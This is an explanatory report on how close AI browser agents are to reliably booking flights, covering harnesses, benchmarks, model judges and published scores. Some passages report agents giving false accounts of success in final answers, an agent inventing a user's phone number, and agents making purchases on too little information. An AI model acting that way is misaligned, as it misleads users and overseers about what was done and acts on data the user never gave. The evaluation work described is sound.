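# How close AI agents are to reliably booking a flight and completing other consumer web tasks

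## What an agent must do to book a flight

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a web page, chooses an action such as a click, and reads the resulting page. Several companies offer browser agents for consumer errands such as ordering goods, reserving a table or filling in an application. Booking a flight is the standard example. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reviewed 102 marketed agents and chose holiday planning, including flights, as the representative task for agents that operate other software.

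Flight booking was an example task for computers before the web existed. In 1977 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center published GUS, a program that planned trips through dialogue with the traveller; the lecture slides *Dialog Systems and Chatbots* reproduce the opening of their paper. GUS worked from a "frame", a kind of form with blanks, or "slots", that the program filled by asking questions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, write that this design dominated commercial dialogue systems for more than thirty years, and that such systems are usually judged by how often the system "booked the right plane flight". The example lasted because most adults have booked a flight themselves and a handful of facts is enough to tell the right ticket from a wrong one.

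The simplest frame-based systems asked the user questions, looked up the answer in a database and reported it. A present-day agent usually has no such direct access to the airline's data. It has to use the same website as human customers, which airlines designed for people who look at the page and click with a mouse.

### The loop and the harness

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes the loop through which a model operates a computer. The developer's program sends the model a task in plain language. The model often begins by asking for a screenshot, then replies with one or more of these actions: click, double-click, scroll, type, wait, press a key, drag, move the pointer, take a screenshot. The program carries them out in order and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model replies without an action, and the program treats the text of that reply as the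 final answer. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls the repeating part the "agent loop", and Google's *Computer use* describes the same cycle for Google's models.

The model acts on the browser only through the software around it, called the harness. OpenAI compares the harness to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". It also determines what the model sees of each page, which actions the model can take and how long it may keep trying, so the same model can get different results in different harnesses. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing "an agent" means testing the model and the harness together. For this reason, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one harness for every model in *ClawBench*, a test of everyday errands on real websites, and they caution that another harness might produce different scores on the same tasks. A claim that a model can or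 cannot book a flight is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies the harness.

The model gets the page as a series of snapshots. If a fare changes or a pop-up opens after a snapshot, the model's next click lands on a page that differs from the one it read.

### Two ways to show a page

A harness can show the model a page as a screenshot or as text. Given a screenshot, the model outputs a position to click. The text can be the page's HTML, but modern pages contain a lot of it. In one example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a single form field labelled "Total Weight (kg)" takes more than 100 lines of HTML. Browsers also keep a much shorter description of each page, the accessibility tree, which exists so that screen readers can serve blind users. In the tree, the same field takes two entries, a heading and a text box, each with a reference number. To fill it in, the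 model sends the harness an instruction to type into element 39. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia front page in all three forms side by side, and in the tree each link is little more than a number, a name and a note on whether it can be clicked.

Neither view is good enough everywhere. Calendars for choosing a travel date are hard to click accurately, because each day may be a cell only 24 pixels wide among thirty others. Vardanyan, who founded a company that makes a browser agent, tried OpenAI's Atlas browser on calendars like this in October 2025. It often failed to select the right day and sometimes spent several minutes trying. Some harnesses draw a numbered label over every clickable element to help the model aim, but on a dense calendar the labels overlap and become unreadable. The tree avoids the aiming problem, but it depends on the site's developers having labelled their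 buttons. Vardanyan reports that even well-known form builders leave the buttons that open calendars and drop-down lists without labels. The tree may also fail to show that a dialog box is covering the rest of the page, so the agent clicks on something underneath. Vardanyan's own system combines the two views. The Atlas trials are a year old, and newer models may well handle the calendars better.

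Which view works best depends partly on the model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared them on workplace web tasks. Replacing the tree with full HTML tended to hurt smaller models more than larger ones from the same family, and adding screenshots to the tree helped the more capable models more. The views also differ in speed and cost. Anthropic says that working from the page's code is fast but uses many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), while screenshots are slower but use fewer. It recommends screenshots for finding a laptop case on Amazon. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test that spans desktop, phone and web, uses only screenshots for its main results because every application has a screen but some don't supply a clean tree.

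### One booking in eight stages

Suppose a user asks an agent to book one adult on the cheapest nonstop flight from New York to Los Angeles on Friday, March 12, 2027, arriving before 6 p.m., with one checked bag, for no more than $400 in total. The order of pages varies by site, but the work falls into eight stages. At each stage, the agent has to remember facts that the next page may not show.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it must carry forward |
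|---|---|---|
| Search | Enters both cities, the date and one adult | The arrival limit, the bag and the price cap, which many search forms have no field for |
| Filter | Restricts the list to nonstop flights that land before 6 p.m. | The bag and the cap, and which filters are still on |
| Choose | Compares the remaining flights by full price | Flight number, date, times and the price shown |
| Fare type | Picks the fare that is cheapest with a bag | What the fare includes, and the new total |
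| Passenger details | Enters name, date of birth and contact details | The traveller's details exactly as the user gave them |
| Extras | Adds one bag if the fare lacks it; declines seats, insurance and the rest | Whether the bag is in the order exactly once, and the new total |
| Payment | Checks the order against the request, gets approval, pays | The approved total and the means of payment |
| Confirmation | Checks that the airline has issued a booking | The booking reference, to hand to the user |

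The request leaves the agent some details to work out. The sample frame for air travel in Jurafsky and Martin has six slots: a city, a date and a time for each end of the journey. The request fills four of them, but the frame has no slots for "nonstop", the bag or the cap. The agent also has to decide whether Newark counts, because "New York" is not an airport, and a wrong guess can pass through all eight stages without raising an error.

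The checked bag causes the most trouble because it comes up once in the request but at least three times in the booking. Suppose one flight costs $210 plus $40 for a bag, and another costs $235 with a bag included. The first ranks higher when flights are sorted by price, but the second is the right choice because the first costs $250 with a bag. An agent that picks the lowest listed price at the "choose" stage has already failed, although every later page will look normal. An agent can just as easily make the opposite mistake by buying the fare that includes a bag, then adding another when the extras page offers one.

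Seat maps also make extras difficult, because prices appear only after a click and seats disappear as other customers buy them, according to an analysis by the researchers Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin that the trade publication PPC Land reported on in January 2026. The researchers watched an agent in ChatGPT Atlas try to book a flight, and the attempt took far longer than a person would have needed and ended in errors. Bain & Company's *is the airline industry ready for agent led bookings* lists selecting extras among the points where agents' bookings often failed, along with identity checks and session time-outs. A time-out may send the agent back to an empty search form, possibly with new prices, so the agent has to rely on the trip details it has retained.

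The agent may have good reason to stop at two stages, when it enters personal data and when it pays. OpenAI tells developers that an agent should never guess personal data, and that typing such data into a form counts as sending it to someone, so the agent should ask first unless the user has specifically approved that use. The rule for payment is stricter, and the agent should always ask immediately before it confirms a financial transaction. An agent that follows these rules will fill in the order and then wait for the user's approval. This pause isn't a failure, though it may feel much like one to a user who wanted to hand over the whole task.

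The last stage is the easiest one to get wrong without noticing. Nothing in the loop checks that a ticket exists, and a run can end simply because the model has stopped issuing actions. Anthropic uses flight booking to illustrate the difference between what an agent reports and what it has achieved. The agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

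### Finding a flight and buying one

Until the choice of a flight, the agent only looks things up. This is a read-only task, so if the agent makes a mistake, it can search again, and the airline's records are unchanged. A purchase is a state-changing task because it alters records on a server: it creates an order, leaves one less seat for sale and charges a card. Zhang and colleagues point out that, besides finding the right page, the agent must now enter the user's details correctly, get them past the site's own checks, and reach the step that commits the order. That step is usually a single message from the browser to the server, called the final request. The user can abandon the booking at any point before it without being charged.

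People often say "booking" when they mean only the read-only part: searching, filtering and choosing flights. In the study by Shome and colleagues, 31 people tried two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus, on three kinds of task. They had the most success with holiday planning, which required an itinerary with flights picked from a list of options. That result is encouraging for the read-only part but provides very little evidence about payment. PPC Land likewise describes a "flight booking demonstration" by an independent developer who connected Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model to a browser. The agent searched Google Flights for trips between Gothenburg and London and tried to proceed to a booking, but the report doesn't mention a ticket.

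Agents do sometimes complete purchases. In *AGENTIC AI TURNS SEARCHES TO SALES*, a reporter for the trade paper Travel Weekly asked the agent in Comet, Perplexity's browser, to buy a flight on Southwest's website. The agent selected the flight and fare, filled in the passenger details, paused for approval as the reporter had requested, and paid. A confirmation email from Southwest arrived moments later. The conditions were favourable because the reporter had already searched for and chosen a flight, was logged in to the airline's site, and had a card stored in the account. The agent therefore did not have to compare flights or enter a card number.

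### Capability and reliability

The Southwest ticket shows that an agent can buy a flight, but not how often the same agent would succeed if a hundred people asked for a hundred different flights. Here, capability means that an agent can do a task sometimes, and reliability means that it does the task nearly every time. Anthropic similarly distinguishes between using a test to answer "Can we do this at all?" and, once the agent passes easily, using it to check whether the agent still does so reliably.

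An agent that books correctly nine times in ten looks the same in a demonstration video as one that does so 999 times in a thousand. The difference matters to users because a careful user has to check every booking the less reliable agent makes, and checking is a good part of the work of booking a flight.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that agents need to be more reliable on tasks where mistakes do more harm. He finds AI research tools more useful than shopping agents, because a research tool produces a text and a shopping agent takes "costly real-world actions". His group is trying to measure reliability "as a separate dimension from capability". He and Cotra disagree about whether skill gained on other tasks will carry over to errands like booking a flight.

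Some failures in booking the flight to Los Angeles are much worse than others. If the agent gives up on the extras page, the user loses some time, but if it buys a seat for the wrong date, March 13, the user may lose the whole fare. The agent can also buy the correct ticket twice if it pays, mistakes a slow confirmation page for an error and pays again.

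## How a booking can be tested without buying a ticket

The most direct way to measure how often an agent books correctly would be to let it buy tickets and count the right ones. At up to $400 a ticket, a hundred runs of the Los Angeles booking could cost researchers $40,000 for a single agent, including any wrong tickets. A cheaper test has to replace either the website or the payment. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trilemma": tests on real websites are hard to repeat, tests on copies leave out the disorder of the real web, and both take a lot of manual work to build.

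### Recorded pages, copies and live websites

Researchers test agents on saved pages, on working copies of websites that they host themselves (a sandbox test), or on the public websites (a live test).

| Test on | What it keeps | What it loses | How far a booking can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | The look of real sites, and the same pages for every agent | Every page that nobody saved | The agent only proposes the next click |
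| Sandbox | Working pages, and a server that researchers can reset and inspect | The clutter and defences of real sites | To an order in an imitation shop |
| Live websites | Real pages, prices and obstacles | Identical conditions from one run to the next | Usually to the search results |

Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 websites, is the best-known test that uses recorded pages. It compares each action an agent proposes with the action a person took on the same page. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the saved copy of a site is never complete, so the agent can only follow that person's route. If the person filtered out connecting flights before sorting by price, an agent that sorted first could still find the right flight on the live site, but the test has no saved page of the sorted, unfiltered results.

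Sandboxes let an agent explore simulated websites freely. *WebArena* (2023) built its sites from open-source software and filled them with data from real ones, so that bot checks (a website's tests for automated visitors) and changing content would not distort comparisons between agents. Its successor, *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), has 20 applications, including a flight-search site modelled on Google Flights. In one sample task, the agent must find the fastest one-way economy flight from JFK to Los Angeles on June 15, 2026, and take the first one listed if several tie. The software restores every site to its starting state before each task, so one agent's mistakes cannot affect the next run.

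The main advantage of a sandbox is access to the server. After a run, Kerboua and colleagues can query the database to see whether a booking exists, which outside researchers can't do with an airline. The sample flight task doesn't use this check because the agent only has to find a flight.

Sandboxes also usually lack pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays, which makes agents look more robust than they are, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their own system generates websites that include these nuisances. Some of the sites also issue a code at the end of a task, calculated from what the agent did there. A wrong action can produce a plausible code that doesn't match the answer key, so an agent that bought the wrong item would submit the wrong code with no sign of its mistake. This method can check a purchase, but only in a shop built for the test. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) fixes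 the starting state of its sites but warns that randomness in the model can still change the result from one run to the next.

Live tests include the complicated date pickers and embedded frames of real sites, which Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, find scarce in simulations. But researchers don't control what a live site shows. Its layout may differ between countries, and a cookie banner may appear only for European visitors. *Back to Basics* (2026) reports results on two popular live tests after removing outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from the researchers' network. This left 536 and 280 tasks, and the paper states that its scores are not comparable with scores on the full sets.

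Most live tests leave out payment. Zhang and colleagues classify both WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, two of the most widely used, as read-only. A good score on either is evidence that an agent can find a flight, but not that it can book one.

### Blocking the final request

ClawBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026, has an agent go through a purchase on a real website and stops the order at the last moment. Its 153 tasks cover 144 sites, and 13 of the tasks are about travel. Participants listed websites they regularly used and proposed realistic errands to do on them.

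1. A person completes the task in the same recording setup that the agents will use. An annotator identifies the final request and notes its address, its type and the fields it must contain.
2. The agent receives the task and the details of a fictional user, Alex Green, including a postal address, a résumé, a working email account and a fake payment card. Each run starts in a fresh browser without cookies or history and lasts at most 30 minutes.
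3. Software attached to the browser monitors outgoing messages. When one matches the final request, the software saves its contents and blocks it. Everything else goes through, so until then the agent is dealing with the real site.
4. The system keeps five records of the run: a video, a screenshot for each step, the network traffic, the agent's messages, and its clicks and keystrokes.
5. A model judge, meaning a language model that decides whether the run succeeded, compares these records with the human's run. It returns pass or fail with its reasons. The agent may take a different route as long as it reaches an equivalent end.

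The blocking appears sound. It caught the final request in the human runs for all 153 tasks and did not stop any ordinary page loads. Zhang and colleagues also examined the messages that the software let through during the agents' runs. Of the 177,687 that were of types that can change data on a server, 464 contained words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment". The researchers inspected these by hand and found that none had completed an order.

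Because blocking ends the booking before the airline replies, the test cannot show whether the airline would have accepted the passenger's details, or whether the agent would have noticed a failed payment or paid twice. ClawBench also gives agents more freedom than a cautious company would. It tells them that the user has authorised everything and that they must not ask for confirmation, whereas OpenAI advises developers to make an agent ask immediately before it pays.

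The selection of tasks matters as much as the blocking. ClawBench excludes errands that require a code sent to a phone or a government ID check, as well as paid subscriptions, sites closed to some regions, and purchases with no safe point to intercept the payment. It also excludes tasks with several irreversible steps, because blocking one message would not make them safe. Some of these exclusions remove the errands that an agent is least likely to finish alone. A ClawBench score therefore covers only errands that one blocked message can make safe, and does not measure whether an agent can book with an airline that requires a phone code.

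The judging rules also allow the judge to pass a run that did everything correctly until the site unexpectedly required phone verification. This may help explain why the published figures show more passes than intercepted final requests. Across eight models and 1,224 runs, the judge's pass rates add up to about 215 passes, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 runs. At least 104 of the passes, nearly half, must therefore come from runs with no intercepted request, so a pass on ClawBench doesn't always mean that the agent took the final step.

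### How far to trust a model judge

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by having a person review all 153 runs by each of two models. The judge agreed with the person on 93.46% of the runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.97% of those by GPT-5.4. The second figure is much weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy than it appears.

GPT-5.4 failed most tasks, so a judge that failed every run would have agreed with the human on 140 of 153 runs, or 91.5%. The actual judge agreed less often. Converting the percentages to whole runs shows that it passed 10 of the GPT-5.4 runs, the human passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they passed none of the same runs. The results for Sonnet 4.6 are reassuring, because the judge passed 51 runs, the human passed 53, and 47 of these were the same.

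So the judge counted about the right number of successes for GPT-5.4 but marked the wrong runs as successful. That may be tolerable for ranking models, but it's a serious problem for anyone studying how the successful runs differed from the rest. It also shows that raw agreement is a weak measure of a judge's accuracy when successes are rare.

Judges on other tests have mostly erred by passing failed runs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges passed runs that people had marked as failures. On one set of 140 runs, WebVoyager's judge passed 45% of the failures, and WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, passed 22%. On a second set of 106 runs, the figures were 60% and 40%. The paper's proposed judge passed 1% of the failures on the first set and 8% on the second. It uses a list of criteria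 written before it examines the run, and looks for the most relevant screenshots for each criterion.

The choice of judge can change an agent's score substantially. WebVoyager's judge gave GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the stricter judge gave the same runs 71.0%. For Fara-7B, a much smaller model, the score fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. The lenient judge inflated the weaker agent's score more, which made the two agents look closer than they were. The lower scores are also inaccurate, because the stricter judge rejected about a third of the runs that people had accepted. Replacing the model in WebVoyager's judge with a newer one was enough to make it stricter. On the set of 140 runs, the updated judge passed only 10% of the failures, but it rejected 44% of the successes, up from 24%.

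Human reviewers make the same kind of mistake. Rosset and colleagues showed their reviewers the new judge's reasoning and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. The reviewers changed about one verdict in six, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. Some of these changes may reflect deference to the judge, but one reviewer's account suggests that the judge had found a real error. The task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The reviewer was inclined to trust the agent because it had set all the filters correctly and sorted by price. The judge's reasoning then identified a cheaper car in the same list of results. A reviewer could just as easily approve a flight to Los Angeles that cost $20 too much.

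### Other ways to get the verdict wrong

Some checks give the wrong result because they accept only one sign of success. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that could create the forum post a task asked for and still fail the test, because it used the site's programming interface and the test required a particular message from the browser. *WAREX* (2025) tested agents on replicas of Amazon, Uber and LinkedIn that came with both a hard-coded check and a model judge, and used the judge because it was more accurate.

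A check on the final request can also pass an incomplete task. In one ClawBench run, an agent was buying a cleanser and a serum from the shop Soko Glam. The record ends while the agent was typing the street address, but the checkout page had already sent a request of the expected form with the address, city and phone fields empty. A check on form alone would have passed this run, and only a comparison with the human's run revealed the missing details. The newer version of ClawBench reports the two checks separately. For the one agent on its leaderboard, the final request had the right form in 48.46% of tasks, but Zhang and colleagues report that its contents were also right in only 18.46%.

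A judge can also pass a failed run if it relies on the agent's own account of what it did. On a DoorDash order for a Big Mac and Chicken McNuggets, the agent said both items were correct and went on to the checkout. But the request it triggered lacked the number that identifies the cart, so the request could not have placed an order. Xue and colleagues found that false statements in final answers were a main reason why WebVoyager's judge passed failed runs, and they designed WebJudge to ignore the final answer.

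The McNuggets run also shows the opposite error. The task, as Zhang and colleagues print it, was to place one 20-piece order. The agent chose a 20-piece box, and the judge marked this wrong on the grounds that it should have been two boxes of ten. The run deserved to fail for other reasons, but here the judge seems to have treated the human's choice as the only right one. But it passed a run on the Make-A-Wish charity's site in which the agent had invented a phone number for the user. If an agent did that on a flight booking, the passenger might never hear about a cancellation.

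Many errands have several right answers, so it helps to decide in advance what makes an answer right. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bag under $75 that is suitable for a full day's backpacking. Many bags qualify, so the researchers write down the conditions and let the agent choose any product that meets them. "The cheapest nonstop flight" is easier to check because usually only one flight qualifies, but two airlines may charge the same fare, and it may be unclear whether the user counts Newark as New York.

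A task's wording can mislead an agent about whether to complete a booking. One WebVoyager task is to "Book a highly-rated hotel" near the Louvre for a weekend in March 2024. Akkil and colleagues note that the agent was only meant to find such a hotel, but could reasonably start entering payment details. The weekend is also long past. More than 75 WebVoyager tasks contain fixed dates like this one, and later researchers have moved them forward, often without explaining how. The choice of new date affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach it.

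### One agent, three scores

Together, these choices can change an agent's score substantially. OpenAI reported that Operator, its browser agent from early 2025, completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. Akkil and colleagues had two people examine each of the 643 tasks, then built a revised set of 535, on which Operator completed 68.6%.

The revision names the website that the agent must use and sets dates relative to the day of the test. A person judges every run against written criteria and may step in to solve a bot check. The researchers also replaced questions that a model could answer from memory, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres, with harder tasks. Part of the drop from 87% must therefore come from harder questions rather than stricter marking, but it is impossible to say how much, because OpenAI left out an unknown number of tasks and did not explain how it judged the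 rest. Akkil and most of the other authors work for Emergence AI, which has its own web agent, so they have a stake in the results, but their complaints are specific enough to check. For example, they point out that the makers of the agent Browser Use had people review the runs that an automatic judge had marked as failed or unclear, but not those it had passed, so the corrections could only raise the score.

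Operator's results varied widely between websites. It completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com. With 35 tasks per site, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The Booking.com result is the most informative one in the audit for travel, because the revised hotel tasks ask the agent only to find a room, so Operator's failures came at steps before payment.

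A year earlier, Xue and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by testing a very simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from WebVoyager, which suggests that about half of that test required hardly any use of the websites. They then assembled Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites, and the same agent solved only 22% of a sample. While looking for tasks to include, they checked 650 from the older Mind2Web collection and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated solution.

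People judged every run on the new test. Operator succeeded in 61% of runs and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 in 56%, while the four other agents succeeded in around 30%. These systems are now old, so their scores are of historical interest. The comparison between tests is still useful because Operator scored 87%, 68.6% or 61% depending on who chose the tasks and who marked the results.

### When the web changes after the run

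The verdict in a live test can also depend on how long after the run the result is checked. An agent may correctly report a fare of $249 on Monday, but a judge who opens the airline's page on Friday may find $310.

Huang and colleagues measured how much changes to the web affect an agent's score. Their test has 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a product or planning a trip, that end in a recommendation or a document rather than a purchase. The judge opens the web pages that the agent cited and checks whether they support its claims. One fixed set of outputs for all 77 tasks scored an average of 68.98% at first, 63.01% when judged again after 20 days, and 61.42% after 30. The outputs had not changed, so the loss of more than seven points came from the web. These scores measure average quality, not success rates, but success rates that depend on live web pages can shift for the same reason.

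A second experiment suggests that after a month, the tasks in a live test are still usable and only the old answers are out of date. Huang and colleagues reran three agents 30 days after their first attempt and judged each round promptly. The scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents finished in the same order by average score. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the comparisons between two agents came out the same way in both rounds. Judging promptly solves most of the problem of outdated answers, and a record of the pages as the agent saw them, like the one ClawBench keeps, allows someone to check the verdict later. Fares and seats can change within hours, so a test of flight booking needs both.

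## What current agents score

The best agents completed 54.55% of the tasks in EverydayBench and 62.3% of those in WebArena-Pro, two broad tests of everyday tasks published in November 2026. Neither test requires an agent to order anything on a real website. ClawBench takes agents through the checkouts of live sites, and its best score is 33.3%, but newer models have since replaced the ones it covers. In narrower tests, the payments company Visa (2026) examined how well agents choose a product, and the consultancy Bain & Company examined whether they can reach an airline's payment page.

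| Test | Models | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverydayBench, November 2026 | 23 combinations of model, harness and settings | 77, using the live web and ending in a report or file | At least 85% from a model judge, with no part below 3 out of 5 | 54.55% |
| WebArena-Pro, November 2026 | 12 models | 300, on copies of websites | The run meets every written criterion | 62.3% |
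| Visa's shopping test, November 2026 | 22 models | 15 scenarios, three attempts at each | The agent finds out all the customer's needs and rightly buys or declines to buy | 82.2% |
| ClawBench, April 2026 | 8 models | 153, on live websites | A model judge finds the result equivalent to a person's | 33.3% |
| Bain's airline test, undated | Not named in the text | Not counted in the text | The agent reaches a payment page | No tool succeeded reliably |

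### Research and planning

EverydayBench mostly measures the work before a purchase. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 42 of the 77 tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each passed 38, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 37. Each task is worth 1.3 percentage points, so these gaps are small. Across all 23 combinations, only 32.30% of runs passed.

Two groups of tasks are most relevant to travel. On the 12 planning tasks, Fable 5.1 passed eight, and four other models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol) passed seven each. On the 25 tasks that involve comparing options and choosing one, which is roughly what an agent does with a list of flights, the best agents passed 12.

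The percentages depend heavily on the pass mark, which Huang and colleagues set at 85%. Opus 5.5 would have passed 85.71% of the tasks with a pass mark of 75%, and 11.69% with one of 95%. The ranking of the agents hardly changes between pass marks of 75% and 90%, so it is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Developers can also set a model's effort, which is how much it reasons before it acts. GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of the tasks at the lowest effort and 45.45% at the highest, which cost about five times as much. It did slightly worse at medium effort than at low.

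Huang and colleagues conclude that the harness also matters substantially, but some of their comparisons change the effort level along with the harness. They report that GPT-6 Sol passed 38.96% of tasks at high effort in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 32.47% at medium effort in another harness, Qwen Code. At medium effort in both, it passed 25 tasks in Qwen Code and 22 in Codex.

EverydayBench's main limitation for flight booking is that agents hardly need to operate a website. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 25 of the tasks with a browser and again with only a search tool, and it passed 32% both times. In one of the browser runs, the agent filled in a travel-insurance form with the destination, dates and cost of the trip. This is similar to entering passenger details, but the form led only to a quote.

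The researchers also repeated any run that crashed or ran out of time until one finished, whereas a user whose booking agent crashed would count that as a failure. The researchers work at several universities, Google Research and the company flowith AI, and they name no funder in the paper's main text.

### Travel tasks on copied websites

WebArena-Pro requires agents to operate websites. GPT-6.1 Sol, running in Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, each completed 187 of the 300 tasks. The agents could take at most 50 browser actions per run.

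Of these tasks, 26 are about travel and use the flight-search site and a site that imitates Airbnb. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 15 of them (57.7%), Kimi 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max Prime each completed 14, and Opus 5.5 completed 13 (50.0%). These scores combine flights with accommodation, so they don't measure success on flight tasks alone. GPT-6.1 Sol's travel score fell between its scores on messaging sites (81.8%) and business software (49.2%).

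Kerboua and colleagues deliberately made the test harder by giving each proposed task to an agent and dropping any that it solved at the first attempt. They also kept a separate set of 100 easier tasks for development. Task selection affected scores: Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, completed 85.7% of the travel tasks in the easier set and 34.6% of those in the main set.

The harness also made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 29.3% of the 300 tasks in a general-purpose research harness and 48.0% in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. All the highest scores come from coding harnesses, so they reflect the harness as well as the model.

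Running these agents is fairly cheap. The whole test cost $166 with GPT-6.1 Sol, or about 55 cents a task, and $386 with Opus 5.5. Public research programmes in Canada and South Korea supported the work, as did the software company ServiceNow, which employs some of the authors.

### Errands on live websites

ClawBench is the closest of these tests to the Los Angeles booking, because agents use the real site until software blocks the final request. Zhang and colleagues ran each model once on every task.

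| Model | All 153 tasks | 13 travel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 3 passed (23.1%) |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 4 passed (30.8%) |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0 passed |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 4 passed (30.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 1 passed (7.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 2 passed (15.4%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 1 passed (7.7%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0 passed |

The eight models together passed 15 of 104 travel runs, or about one in seven. Some of the runs that passed may not have reached the final request.

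The paper's main table and appendix give different scores for travel. The figures above come from the main table, which Zhang and colleagues call authoritative. The appendix gives both Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash about 15%, or two of 13 tasks, while the main table gives Sonnet 4.6 three and Gemini 3 Flash four. The difference is only one or two tasks per model, but it halves Gemini 3 Flash's score.

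Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any of the eight models, and none was completed by all eight. People completed all 153, in a median time of just under four and a half minutes. Sonnet 4.6 took a median of about ten minutes and cost an average of $7.51 per task.

Results also varied by type of task. According to ClawBench's appendix, Sonnet 4.6 completed about 10 of 16 shopping tasks but none of the eight job-search tasks. Only one of the six models in that breakdown completed any job-search tasks. Researchers at universities and AI companies wrote the paper, and its main text names no funder.

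All eight models are now out of date, and later runs provide little data on newer ones. Zhang and colleagues added a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, but its leaderboard lists only one agent, the one that passed 18.46%. After the new set came out, NAIL Group, the team behind ClawBench, still listed 33.3% as the top score to date in its project description. TIGER-Lab, which hosts the leaderboard, accepts results from other researchers and publishes full recordings of the runs, so anyone can regrade them.

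*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) also tested agents on 152 ClawBench tasks, but gave them written instructions for the task or website at hand. These instructions were derived from successful runs, human demonstrations and the marking criteria. The scores can therefore show whether the instructions help, but not how often an agent would succeed at an errand that nobody had prepared it for.

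### Tests by Visa and Bain

Visa's test concerns the conversation before a purchase. In each scenario, a customer, played by another AI agent, wants a television, a laptop or a hair appliance but mentions only some of the requirements. The agent being tested has to ask for the rest. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) lists needs in the television scenario such as Dolby Vision, a 30-day return period and compatibility with a child's games console. If no product meets all the requirements, the correct decision is to buy nothing.

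The 22 models passed 57.2% of their attempts overall. A version of Google's Gemini 4 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored highest, at about 82%, according to Roberts, while a Claude agent scored 76% and an OpenAI agent 64%. The worst model passed 28.9%. Asking good questions seems to have helped. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of attempts, while the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026) reported that Visa's announcement in Taiwan a week later gave a slightly lower overall pass rate of 56.6%.

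The failures are more worrying than the pass rate because the agent still made a purchase in 54% of them. Since 42.8% of attempts failed, about 23% of all attempts ended in a purchase that either didn't meet the customer's needs or rested on too little information. An agent could similarly buy a flight without asking whether Newark was acceptable. The agent succeeded in all three attempts at only 34.2% of scenarios.

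Visa ran the study and sells products for payments by AI agents, so it has a commercial interest both in agents that look promising and in problems that its products might solve. The test doesn't yet cover checkout, payment or placing an order, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can finish booking a flight.

Bain's test covers more of that second half. Its consultants tried to book travel with several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. They used browser agents, tools supplied by the travel agencies, and airline-site links generated by a language model. They counted an attempt as a success if it reached the payment page, and no single tool did so reliably. Attempts went better on the travel agencies' sites than on the airlines' own, and the browser agents often needed human help.

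This is weak evidence about how often agents fail, because the text doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models. It's also unclear how many of the successes were correct bookings. By Bain's definition, an agent that reached the payment page with a ticket for March 13 instead of March 12 would have succeeded.

In a separate test, Bain gave three major language models 60 requests for flights on the main routes of three large European airlines. The models consulted airlines' own websites only about 5% of the time, and they often directed users to a travel agency even when an airline was their first choice. Bain names no outside sponsor in the brief. But it sells advice to companies, and it urges airlines in the brief to rebuild their systems for AI agents, so it had some reason to emphasise the difficulties.

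### The newest models

There appear to be no published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on tasks on live websites that end in an order or a booking, such as the Los Angeles one. Visa's study included Gemini 4, but its test stops before the checkout. Princeton University's leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web*, an established source of scores for live websites, has paused adding new models while its maintainers work on measuring reliability.

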